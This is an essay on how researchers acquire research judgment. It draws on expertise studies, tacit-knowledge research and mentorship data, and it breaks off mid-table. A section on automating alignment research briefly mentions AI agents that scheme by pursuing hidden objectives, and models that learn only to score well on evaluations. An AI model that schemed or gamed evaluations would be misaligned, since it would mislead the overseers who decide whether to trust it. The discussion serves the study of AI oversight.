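# How research judgment is acquired and how long it takes

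## What is research judgment, and why does it matter who has it?

Research judgment is the ability to make good decisions in research where no rule gives the answer. Researchers often call it "research taste". They need it to decide which of twelve rough ideas deserves the next six months, whether an odd number in a table is a discovery or a bug, and whether a rival laboratory's surprising paper is right. Much of research doesn't require it, because there are rules to follow. For example, anyone who follows the textbook steps for a confidence interval gets the same interval.

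How people acquire research judgment is an old question about science. It has a newer form in AI safety, where some researchers plan to have AI systems do much of the work while people direct it and decide whether to rely on it.

### How much "taste" covers

*Research Taste*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah (2021), who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives a similarly narrow definition in *Research Taste Exercises*. He describes taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems, though he calls the piece a rough note that he might not stand by on reflection. Neel Nanda (2025), who works in the same field and has supervised more than twenty papers, uses the term more broadly in *How I Think About My Research Process*. He includes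 choosing problems, noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look, designing experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses, and finding the most interesting story that the results can support.

How long taste takes to learn depends on how it is defined. Olah uses the word to mean choosing problems well, which is the slowest part to learn of what Nanda means by it. Olah points out that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on problem choice each year, while a single experiment can fail within hours.

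The wider sense is more useful for studying how people learn, because its parts can be examined separately. One part is choosing a problem, which may itself have two parts. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* (2025) separates recognising that a problem exists (patients have coughs and fevers, but also symptoms that fit no known illness) from defining the problem (a variant of a known virus, a new virus, or something else). Designing an experiment and reading its result are further parts. So is assessing other people's work, which neither Olah nor Nanda lists separately, although it is the main task of journal reviewers and grant panels.

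A cruder distinction, between tactical and strategic judgment, cuts across these parts. Tactical judgment concerns experiments, analyses and single results, and a researcher learns within hours or weeks whether a decision was right. Strategic judgment concerns problems and directions, and learning whether a decision was right takes months or years. A decision's feedback loop is the path from the decision to evidence about whether it was right. Evaluative judgment, the ability to assess other people's work, can have a feedback loop of any length, or none.

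### Twenty-nine decisions

Olah and Nanda write from their own experience. For something more systematic there is an interview study by Price, Kim and colleagues (2021), *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*. They asked 52 successful scientists and engineers how they had solved a problem from their own work, then combed the accounts for decisions. They arrived at 29, in six groups:

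- Selection and goals: what matters in the field, whether the problem suits the solver's expertise, and what would count as success.
- Framing: which features matter, which predictive framework to use, how to narrow the problem, what related problems exist, what solutions are conceivable, and whether the problem is solvable at all.
- Planning: what to simplify, how to break the problem up, where the hardest or least certain part lies, what information is missing, what comes first, and how to get the information.
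- Interpretation: how to analyse the data, how to organise it, how far to believe it, how it compares with predictions, whether any anomaly is significant, what conclusions follow, and which solution is best.
- Reflection: whether the assumptions still hold, whether the solver needs to know more, whether the approach is working, and how good the solution is.
- Implications and communication: what the result means more widely, who the audience is, and how to present the work.

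The "predictive framework" in the second group matters most for anyone hoping to teach research judgment. It is an expert's working model of the thing under study, detailed enough to predict what will happen if some part of it changes. Price and colleagues found that experts in different fields faced much the same decisions but made them with frameworks specific to their own field. A chemist who moves into machine learning therefore knows which questions to ask but may answer them badly without a predictive framework for the new field.

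The study is limited because people tend to remember their successes as more orderly than they were, and because a sample of successful people cannot show which decisions distinguish them from unsuccessful ones.

### One project, from idea to paper

Nanda divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. In an invented example that follows these stages, a doctoral student has a dozen ideas. One is to test whether language models become more likely to agree with customers who are wrong when companies fine-tune them (train them further) on transcripts of courteous customer service. She picks that idea partly because another group has already published 500 false claims for testing models, but she has to decide whether to trust that test set.

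A researcher fine-tunes a small model and reads a couple of hundred answers. The model does agree with more of the customer's false claims, but almost all of the increase is in arithmetic. She could ignore this, but she investigates and comes up with two explanations. The model may have become more deferential, or it may have lost some of its arithmetic ability and can no longer tell that the customer is wrong. She could distinguish between these by asking the model the same sums without a customer's claim, because a model that had lost arithmetic ability would still get them wrong. Repeating the original measurement on a bigger model would not separate the two explanations.

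The model answers the sums correctly when they are asked on their own, and its rate of agreement with false sums has risen from 20% to 34%. This looks like deference, but two more training runs give 23% and 25%. After further runs, the effect seems real but small. In week ten, she can move on to larger models or drop the project for the next idea on her list, and she continues. Finally, she must decide whether to claim in the paper that courteous training data makes models deferential, or only that these transcripts made these models deferential on arithmetic.

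| Decision | Kind | When evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Pick this idea over the other eleven | Strategic | Months for a result, a year or more to see whether anyone builds on it |
| Trust the published false claims | Tactical (and evaluative) | An afternoon if she checks fifty by hand, otherwise perhaps never |
| Chase the arithmetic anomaly | Tactical | Days |
| Use bare sums as the control | Tactical | Hours to run, weeks if a colleague has to spot a flaw in the design |
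| Believe the jump to 34% | Tactical | A day or two of further runs |
| Press on at week ten | Strategic | Months |
| Choose how much to claim | Tactical | A week from colleagues, months from reviewers, possibly years from a replication |

Only two of the seven are strategic, and the feedback on them is poor as well as slow. If the paper fails, the cause may be a bad idea, a bug in her code, or a larger group publishing first. She will also never find out what the idea she passed over in week ten would have produced. Psychologists have studied, in other professions, the conditions that determine how much people can learn from such feedback.

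### How to tell who has it

One clean way to measure research judgment is to score forecasts. Before a replication runs, a researcher states a probability *p* that the original finding will hold up. The outcome *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over many questions, with lower scores better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the finding holds and 0.64 if it fails, while a person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. But forecasts test judgment only on questions that resolve soon enough to score and that somebody has already framed, so a superb forecaster might never think of an experiment worth running.

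Planted errors suit evaluative judgment better. An experimenter puts known mistakes into a manuscript and counts how many a reader catches. The test has definite right answers, which is rare in measuring research judgment, but it covers only the mistakes the experimenter thought of. It doesn't measure whether the reader would notice that a flawless study was pointless. And unless the experimenter also counts false alarms, a reader who objects to everything will score very well.

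Editors and authors can also rate reviews for thoroughness or usefulness, but these ratings depend on the rater's own judgment. A confident, detailed review can score well even if it is wrong, and a blind spot shared by the editor and the reviewer will not show up in the rating.

The remaining evidence of judgment is what happens to the work later. Replication tests whether a result was true, but unimportant results can replicate too. Citations are a closer measure of importance, but they also depend on fashion and fame, and some come from people explaining why the paper was wrong. Both take years to accumulate, and each researcher provides very few cases. Suppose one researcher's projects succeed six times in ten and another's four times in ten, which is a large gap in skill. After ten projects each, the weaker researcher will still have done at least as well as the stronger one about 24%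 of the time. Ten projects is roughly three years of feedback at the rate Olah describes.

In a chapter for the OECD, Wieman and Price propose observing the decisions themselves, through assessments designed to reveal particular ones. This avoids waiting for outcomes, but someone still has to say what a good decision would have been. That usually means asking experts, whose own judgment then becomes the standard.

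### The plan to automate alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it resembles the student's project, in which researchers provoke a model into misbehaving, change the training, and measure whether the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Other work has no such measurement, such as trying to determine whether we can learn anything about far more capable models from tests on today's.

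The idea of having AI do this work dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's Superalignment team, which later collapsed, said that it aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The motive is mostly speed. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI could accelerate the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, who then run out of time. He wants developers to aim first for AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks even that would not necessarily make people redundant, since safety might still depend on human supervision and evaluation. He is more hopeful about automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check than about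 automating conceptual research, which people have to evaluate by thinking hard about it.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe a version of the plan in order to criticise it. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirm that they are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. They use those agents to gather evidence that each next generation is safe, automate more of the research as they go, and hand over primary responsibility once agents outperform humans at every relevant task. In the early stages, people still make most of the judgments that no rule settles, such as whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has improved or only learned to score well, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Later, their role is more like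 that of a funding body reading the results of a grant. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human judgment is systematically flawed on many such tasks, and that developers could act on an over-optimistic verdict and deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake.

AI agents already do some empirical research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten known failures, with 28 people experienced in AI safety as the human baseline. The results cover only tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and the paper cautions that they may not carry over to open-ended research.

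David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, makes a similar distinction. He expects AI to take over the execution of well-specified experiments first, then open-ended technical work, then turning vague worries into precise questions, and finally deciding which directions matter. He argues that good direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. His own team does the work he puts last in this forecast, and he concedes that he has little quantitative evidence on how well AI turns worries into questions.

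### The argument for starting early

An overseer is a person who directs AI-produced research and decides whether to rely on its results. If the plan goes ahead, much will depend on how good overseers are. The argument below is about when they have to start learning.

1. Overseers need research judgment.
2. Research judgment comes only from doing research.
3. Doing enough research to acquire it takes years.
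4. Therefore the people who will oversee automated research must start doing research before AI systems take the work over.

The first premise rests on the division of labour just described, in which agents run the experiments but somebody still has to choose among directions and decide which outputs to believe. Some practitioners' views support the second. Nanda thinks a mentor can speed up learning a good deal, but that "you ultimately learn by doing". Olah warns against waiting for a brilliant insight before starting hands-on work, because "You can't have research taste in a vacuum." The third premise follows from slow feedback, since someone who tests three ideas a year has tested only fifteen after five years.

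The conclusion follows from the premises for two separate reasons. The first is lead time, which is how long it takes to train a person to do the job. If the lead time is *L* years and AI systems take over the research *T* years from now, anyone who is to be ready by then must start within *T* − *L* years. If *L* is larger than *T*, it is already too late to start and be ready in time. The second is that people learn research judgment by doing research. Once agents run the experiments, beginners may no longer experience the hundreds of small failures that earlier researchers learned from, so people who start late could find it harder to catch up.

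The first consideration depends on two lengths of time, and people disagree about both. The second consideration would hold even if automation were decades away, as long as the "only" in the second premise is correct.

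## When does experience make judgment better?

The argument for starting early assumes that people who do research for long enough learn to judge it well. Experience improves judgment in some occupations but hardly at all in others. After ten years on the job, a fire commander can often tell that a house is about to collapse, but a stockbroker still isn't much good at picking shares. The difference is mostly due to the job, and research involves both kinds of decision.

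### Intuition as recognition

Much of what psychologists know about expert intuition began with studies of chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but no more of them. He also found that a master could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. On middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. In this experiment, the master's memory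 was better only for positions that made sense as chess, though later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards.

To find out what the master was remembering, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as the players rebuilt the boards. Pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart were usually related, for instance because they defended each other or stood side by side. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one about as often as chance would predict. Chase and Simon treated each quick run as a "chunk", a group of pieces that the player remembers as a single unit. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three very familiar types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders.

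They had predicted that all the players would hold about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled more chunks as well as larger ones, possibly because he also had a way of grouping the chunks. The study tested only one player at each level, although the recall scores agreed closely with de Groot's.

Herbert Simon later built a general account of intuition on this work. In his account, a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. He and Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. The master sees a promising move much as anyone sees that a friend is tired.

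The same account fits people who work under pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option before acting, though he had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved to another option only if they couldn't fix the problem. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

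A supervisor who glances at a student's graph and suspects a bug is probably doing something similar. If so, research intuition should help much less in an unfamiliar field, just as the master's memory helped much less on a random board. This would fit Price and colleagues' finding that predictive frameworks are specific to a field.

### Regular cues and the chance to learn them

Klein admired experts, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how often they go wrong. He first saw this in his own work as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly useless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

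Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to locate their disagreement about intuitive expertise and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concludes that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains regular cues to what is going on and they have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, states much the same requirements.

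Fires meet the requirement for regular cues, because a building that is about to collapse usually gives some sign of it. Share prices don't, because traders would already have acted on any public sign that a share was cheap. Cues can be regular without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the cards follow stable odds, so skill shows over time.

Where cues are weak, even long experience may not help much. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think the formula did better because people are bad at noticing weak cues and use the ones they do notice inconsistently, whereas a formula gives a cue the same weight every time.

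One of their examples comes from research itself. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various realistic studies. The experts answered by intuition and chose badly, though they knew the rules that would have given better answers. Poor feedback may be part of the reason. When a study with too few participants finds no effect, the researcher can't easily tell whether the idea was wrong or the sample was too small.

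Kahneman and Klein recommend evaluating a person's judgment by looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it, rather than relying on how confident the person feels. A lucky guess and a skilled judgment can feel the same to the person making them.

### Which experts are any good?

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that research had reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about how well experts perform because it had studied different jobs. Psychologists of decision-making, who found poor performance, had looked mainly at people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive psychologists, who found good performance, had looked at people such as physicists, who work on problems that stay the same.

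Shanteau found good evidence of expertise in astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians, accountants, livestock judges and grain inspectors, among others. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. The good performers tended to work on predictable problems, have plenty of experience and get usable feedback.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. They also describe how it leads to overconfidence. Someone who gets ample feedback on short-term judgments becomes confident, with good reason, and then carries that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is slow, sparse and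 ambiguous.

Researchers seem to be in this position. A scientist who has run thousands of experiments has had thousands of chances to improve her tactical judgment, but perhaps only a few dozen to improve her strategic judgment. Shanteau lists physicists among the experts who perform well, but a physicist can be excellent at solving problems and only average at choosing which ones to work on.

Colleagues may not notice whether experience has improved someone's judgment. Klein's field generally identifies experts by asking their peers, while Kahneman's compares their decisions with the best available formula, so a clinician whose peers consider her an expert can still do poorly against the formula. Larrick and Feiler define expertise partly as superior performance that a person can reproduce. By that standard, a scientist's reputation for good taste is weak evidence that her taste is good.

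### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and he was always right because he was carrying typhoid from one tongue to the next on his unwashed hands.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, where feedback is poor, missing or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate. The blog post *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes one of his examples, weather forecasting, where forecasters soon find out whether it rained.

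Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the idea more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches or differs only by random error, and wicked if it differs systematically.

Their example is a manager who hires people using a test and wants to know how well it predicts performance. He never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. The local university may lower its admission standards without him noticing, so this year's applicants are weaker than those he learned from. The people he hires may do well because he gives them excellent mentors. Or he may be judging by something irrelevant, such as looks.

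Experience can mislead researchers in several ways. They never see the results of projects they turned down. If a lab head gives her favourite idea to her best student and it succeeds, she learns little about the idea, because the student's skill may explain the success. In a fast-moving field, a lesson about what small language models can't do may be out of date before anyone applies it. Irrelevant cues, such as a confident presentation, might also sway researchers' judgment.

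Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever hurt them once and so never find out that they were wrong about it. A student whose first attempt at a method fails because of a bug may drop the method for good and never learn that she misjudged it.

The argument about starting early depends heavily on whether mismatches are random or systematic. More experience averages out random error, but it may do nothing to correct a systematic mismatch. Someone who spends twenty years in a wicked environment could become more confident in the wrong lesson.

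People can sometimes build a kind environment on purpose. Hogarth and Emre Soyer let people watch many runs of a simulated random process before they answered probability questions that most people get wrong. The participants' answers were quite accurate, and they were confident in them. This works when somebody already knows how the process behaves well enough to simulate it.

### Does it matter how people practise?

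Anders Ericsson, a Swedish psychologist, thought that doing a job was not enough to become an expert at it. In 1993 he published *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. Deliberate practice is effortful work, with immediate feedback, on tasks that are designed to improve a particular skill and usually set by a teacher. For a violinist, repeating one difficult passage under instruction counts as deliberate practice, but giving a concert does not.

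Their best-known evidence came from 30 violin students at a music academy in West Berlin. The professors thought ten of them could have careers as international soloists. Ten more were good violinists in the same department, and ten were training to be music teachers in a department with lower admission standards. The students kept diaries for a week and estimated how much they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. By the age of 18, the best group had practised alone for an average total of 7,410 hours, the good group 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420.

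These numbers depend on adults' memories of their childhoods. They also can't show that practice caused the difference, because nobody assigned children to practise more or less. A gifted child may practise more because she does well at it and people praise her for it.

In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants. They asked how much of the variation in performance went with variation in accumulated practice:

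| Field | Share of variation in performance |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

A later correction changed these figures by only a point or two. The share was also higher for predictable activities such as running (24%) than for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%), which is roughly what Kahneman and Klein would expect. The surprising figure for professions doesn't mean that surgeons don't need training, because it concerns differences among people who had nearly all practised a good deal. It also comes from a small number of studies that measured practice in very different ways.

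Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violinist study in 2019, with 39 players in three groups and interviewers who didn't know which group each player belonged to. The least accomplished players had practised for about 6,000 hours by the age of 20. The good and the best players had both practised for about 11,000, so the hours didn't distinguish those two groups. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in skill, roughly half as much as in the original data.

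In a 2019 paper, Ericsson and Kyle Harwell objected that the meta-analysis had counted activities that lacked a teacher, individual goals or immediate feedback. When they kept only the studies that they thought came close enough to the original definition, practice explained 29% of the variation, or 61% after they corrected for unreliable measurement. The objection has some force, since an hour in a lecture is very different from an hour with a violin teacher. But the 1993 study had itself measured hours of practising alone, and when Macnamara and Maitra counted only practice that a teacher had designed, it predicted skill no better than solitary practice did.

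Ability may account for part of what is left over. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) write in *Domain-General Models of Expertise* that studies of experts are too small and selective to show how much ability matters among them. They think research on ordinary jobs is much clearer and shows that cognitive ability predicts performance even among people with long experience.

None of this work measured research judgment, but Ericsson's strict definition still shows how little deliberate practice most researchers get. A supervisor can give a student an old dataset with a known flaw and tell her within the hour whether she found it, which is close to deliberate practice. Exercises in choosing a research direction are much harder to set, because the teacher doesn't know the answer either unless she uses old projects with known outcomes. So if Ericsson was right about what builds expertise, researchers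 may be going without deliberate practice in choosing directions, the part of the job they learn most slowly.

### The ten-year rule

The claim that expertise takes ten years also comes from chess. Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that players need about a decade of serious play, or at least 10,000 hours, to reach the top. Ericsson and his co-authors extended the ten-year figure to other fields, and reported that the best violinists they studied had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by age 20. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) turned the 10,000-hour figure into a popular rule.

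The 10,000-hour rule is a poor guide to how long people need to become useful. The figure was an average for ten people, not a threshold. The rule also describes how long it takes to reach the top of a crowded competition, which depends on how hard everyone else is practising. Kahneman and Klein point out that chess players are impressive well before their tenth year and that most skills take much less practice than chess mastery. For example, a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them.

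Ten years may also be too few, since a person who gets no usable feedback could work for thirty years without improving. Clinicians' learning curves give a better idea of how long it takes to become competent at a demanding job. For research, though, it probably makes more sense to count how often researchers find out whether they were right than to count years.

### How many outcomes does it take?

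Suppose one researcher's choices succeed 60% of the time, another's succeed 50% of the time, and every choice clearly succeeds or fails. How many outcomes would an observer need to see to tell that the better researcher's success rate is above 50%?

The usual statistical standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. The observer accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference from 50% when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of outcomes is then approximately

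*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A researcher at 50% would average 97 successes in 194 attempts, and one at 60% would average about 116. The observer's cut-off falls between them, at 111.

A researcher who runs five experiments a week will produce 194 outcomes in about 39 weeks. One who finishes three projects a year will need about 65 years. Larger differences in skill show up sooner:

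| Success rate, compared with 50% | Outcomes needed | At five experiments a week | At three projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 39 weeks | 65 years |
| 70% | 47 | 9 weeks | 16 years |
| 80% | 20 | 4 weeks | 7 years |

A doctoral student could learn within a year that her choice of experiments is moderately good, while a professor could retire without learning the same about her choice of projects. Both would need more outcomes if they couldn't always tell success from failure. If they misjudged one outcome in five, a true success rate of 60% would look like 56%, and they would need about 543 outcomes instead of 194.

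This is too pessimistic as a model of learning, though. It measures how long it takes to prove that someone has skill, and people can improve without proof. It also reduces a project to a single yes or no, when a real project teaches a researcher much more. She may find out in the second month that the data were too noisy, and in the fifth that a rival method was easier than it looked. Knowing why a project failed can change how she chooses the next one.

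People also learn from projects that aren't their own. Someone who closely follows 30 projects a year, three of hers and 27 of her colleagues', will see 194 outcomes in about six and a half years. She has to see the failures as well, or she is like Hogarth's manager, who knows only about the people he hired. Researchers seldom publish failed projects, so she will find few of them in journals, but a student in a busy laboratory hears about them every week.

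## How do scientists pass on what they cannot write down?

A student who hears about her colleagues' failures every week also learns things that nobody sets out to teach her, such as which odd results interest her supervisor and which ones he ignores. After a year or two she reacts the same way, often without being able to say why. This is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi brought the idea into the study of science, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for instance, can't explain how they stay upright, and reading the physics doesn't keep a beginner from falling off.

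Polanyi thought that much of scientific research can't be written down, and that a newcomer therefore has to learn it as an apprentice, by watching and copying someone who can already do it. If he was right, courses and handbooks can shorten the training only so far. How far depends on how much of their unstated knowledge scientists could put into words if they tried.

### Seeing one problem as another

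Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, thought that students absorb much of this unspoken knowledge from their problem sheets. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he called a field's standard worked problems its "exemplars".

One of his examples is Newton's second law, which students learn as *f* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration). They can't solve much with it in that form. For a body in free fall it becomes

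*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²,

and for a simple pendulum it becomes

*mg* sin *θ* = −*ml* d²*θ*/d*t*².

Here *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *s* the distance fallen, *l* the pendulum's length and *θ* its angle from the vertical. A student can memorize the law and still be unable to write the second equation, because she can't tell from the law alone which part of the weight pulls the bob along its arc. After solving enough problems, she can see that a new problem resembles one she has already solved. Kuhn thought she had learned to see the resemblance directly, without following a rule.

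Kuhn's account is close to Simon's account of intuition as recognition, but Kuhn's examples are physics problems such as the pendulum, while Simon's are chess positions. Kuhn argued from history and his own education and ran no experiments. His account also works better for solving problems than for choosing them, because choosing problems is much harder to set as an exercise.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

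*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), traces how tacit knowledge of a new laser passed from one laboratory to the next. In the late 1960s many physicists wanted more powerful gas lasers, which meant running them at higher pressure. At high pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of energising it evenly. In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It sent the current across the laser rather than along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. Physicists called it the transversely excited atmospheric laser, or TEA laser.

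The device was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he wrote to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at five in North America. Success was easy to judge because a laser either works or doesn't.

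Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*, and a journal article followed in June 1970. Several laboratories tried to build the laser from written sources, including preprints and internal reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from these alone. Scientists at the laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved a person moving for a long period.

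It also mattered whom they asked. Every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Many scientists who visited the right laboratory still couldn't build a working laser when they got home, and had to go back. One reason was that the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how a later version worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead from it to the top electrode too long. A long lead has a high inductance, which slows the rise of the current, and this laser depended on very short pulses. A visitor to a working laser would have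 seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and could have copied it without knowing why it was there.

Some scientists also withheld information. The universities saw each other as competitors, and one of Collins's interviewees said he answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't tell them everything, so visitors who didn't know what to ask could leave without the information they needed. Most of the help within Britain came from a defence laboratory that was too far ahead to worry about rivals.

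Collins offered the case as an illustration and admitted that it probably suited his argument unusually well. The field was new, so few people had learned its skills as students, and much of the knowledge was embodied in equipment that he could see. The study is also about making a device work, not deciding whether it is worth making. But the builders got good feedback and still needed help from someone who had done it before. Strategic judgment, which gets much poorer feedback, is probably no easier to learn from papers.

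### Which parts could someone write down?

Once somebody knows that the capacitor lead must be short, they can publish that instruction. Collins mentions a later article that gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and even manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build from it but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite.

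In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unspoken. The research examples below are only illustrations.

| Kind | Why it stays unspoken | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People hide it, don't think to mention it, or don't realise that others need it | The length of the capacitor lead | Yes, with effort |
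| Somatic | It depends on a trained body and brain | Dissecting a fly's brain without tearing it | A description is possible, but the reader still has to practise |
| Collective | It belongs to a community and changes as the community does | How much evidence a field expects for a surprising claim | Collins thinks not, and a newcomer has to spend time in the community |

The third kind is the most contentious. According to Keith Taber's review of the book, Collins locates this knowledge in society itself and treats individuals as parasites on it. Collins's 1974 paper gives the example of the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in ink, but a capital *X* may mean something else, and *x* may stand for a different number in the next equation. Anyone who tries to write out all the rules ends up with a list of every past use of *x* and still can't use it to interpret the next one.

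A lot of research judgment may be relational. The supervisor who ignores an odd result may have seen three like it disappear when somebody recalibrated the instrument, and she could say so if a student asked. Interviewers got similar knowledge from the nurses who could spot infected babies. Collins (2001) studied a measurement on sapphire that Russian physicists made about twenty years before anyone in the West could repeat it. He attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, but he also suggested that slightly fuller experimental reports would help.

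A sense of what a field will find important seems to belong more to the group than to any one scientist, and a written guide to it would soon go out of date. Newcomers probably have to spend time with people in the field to acquire it, though Collins later argued that they can learn to talk and reason like those people without doing the work themselves.

### Do good teachers make good scientists?

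If scientists learn judgment from other scientists, people who train with outstanding researchers should do better than equally able people who train with ordinary ones. Students of outstanding researchers do better on average, but those researchers get to pick from the best students, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the teaching.

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied American Nobel laureates. Of the 92 who had done their prize-winning research in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdocs or junior collaborators. Laureates told her that, more than facts, these masters had taught them standards and ways of thinking, including a sense of which problems were important. That is a good description of research judgment. However, the figures don't show how much the training helped, because Zuckerman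 had no comparison group of equally promising students who had trained with less eminent scientists, and she described how gifted students and eminent masters sought each other out. Laureates can also nominate people for the prize, which may have helped their former students win.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi used records of about 37,000 mentors and protégés. They matched scientists whose mentors later won a major prize with scientists whose mentors had looked similar at the time but never won one. The protégés of the future winners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves or reach other marks of eminence. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. A perceptive student may have noticed something about a future prizewinner that a publication list didn't show, and that student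 might have done well anywhere. The mentor's prize may also have brought attention to everyone who had trained with them.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examines a case in which professors lost their posts for reasons unrelated to their students. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934 Germany's universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while Hamburg lost none.

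Waldinger scored each professor by the citations to their papers from 1925 to 1932 and used the average score in each department as its quality. A department with professors scoring 1, 2 and 3 has a quality of 2, which falls to 1.5 if it loses the professor scoring 3. He followed 690 people who received mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' results in departments that had lost professors with the change elsewhere, so a permanent advantage such as Göttingen's reputation could not produce the result. The last column shows the estimated effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely departments differ.

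| Outcome | All students | Effect of better faculty |
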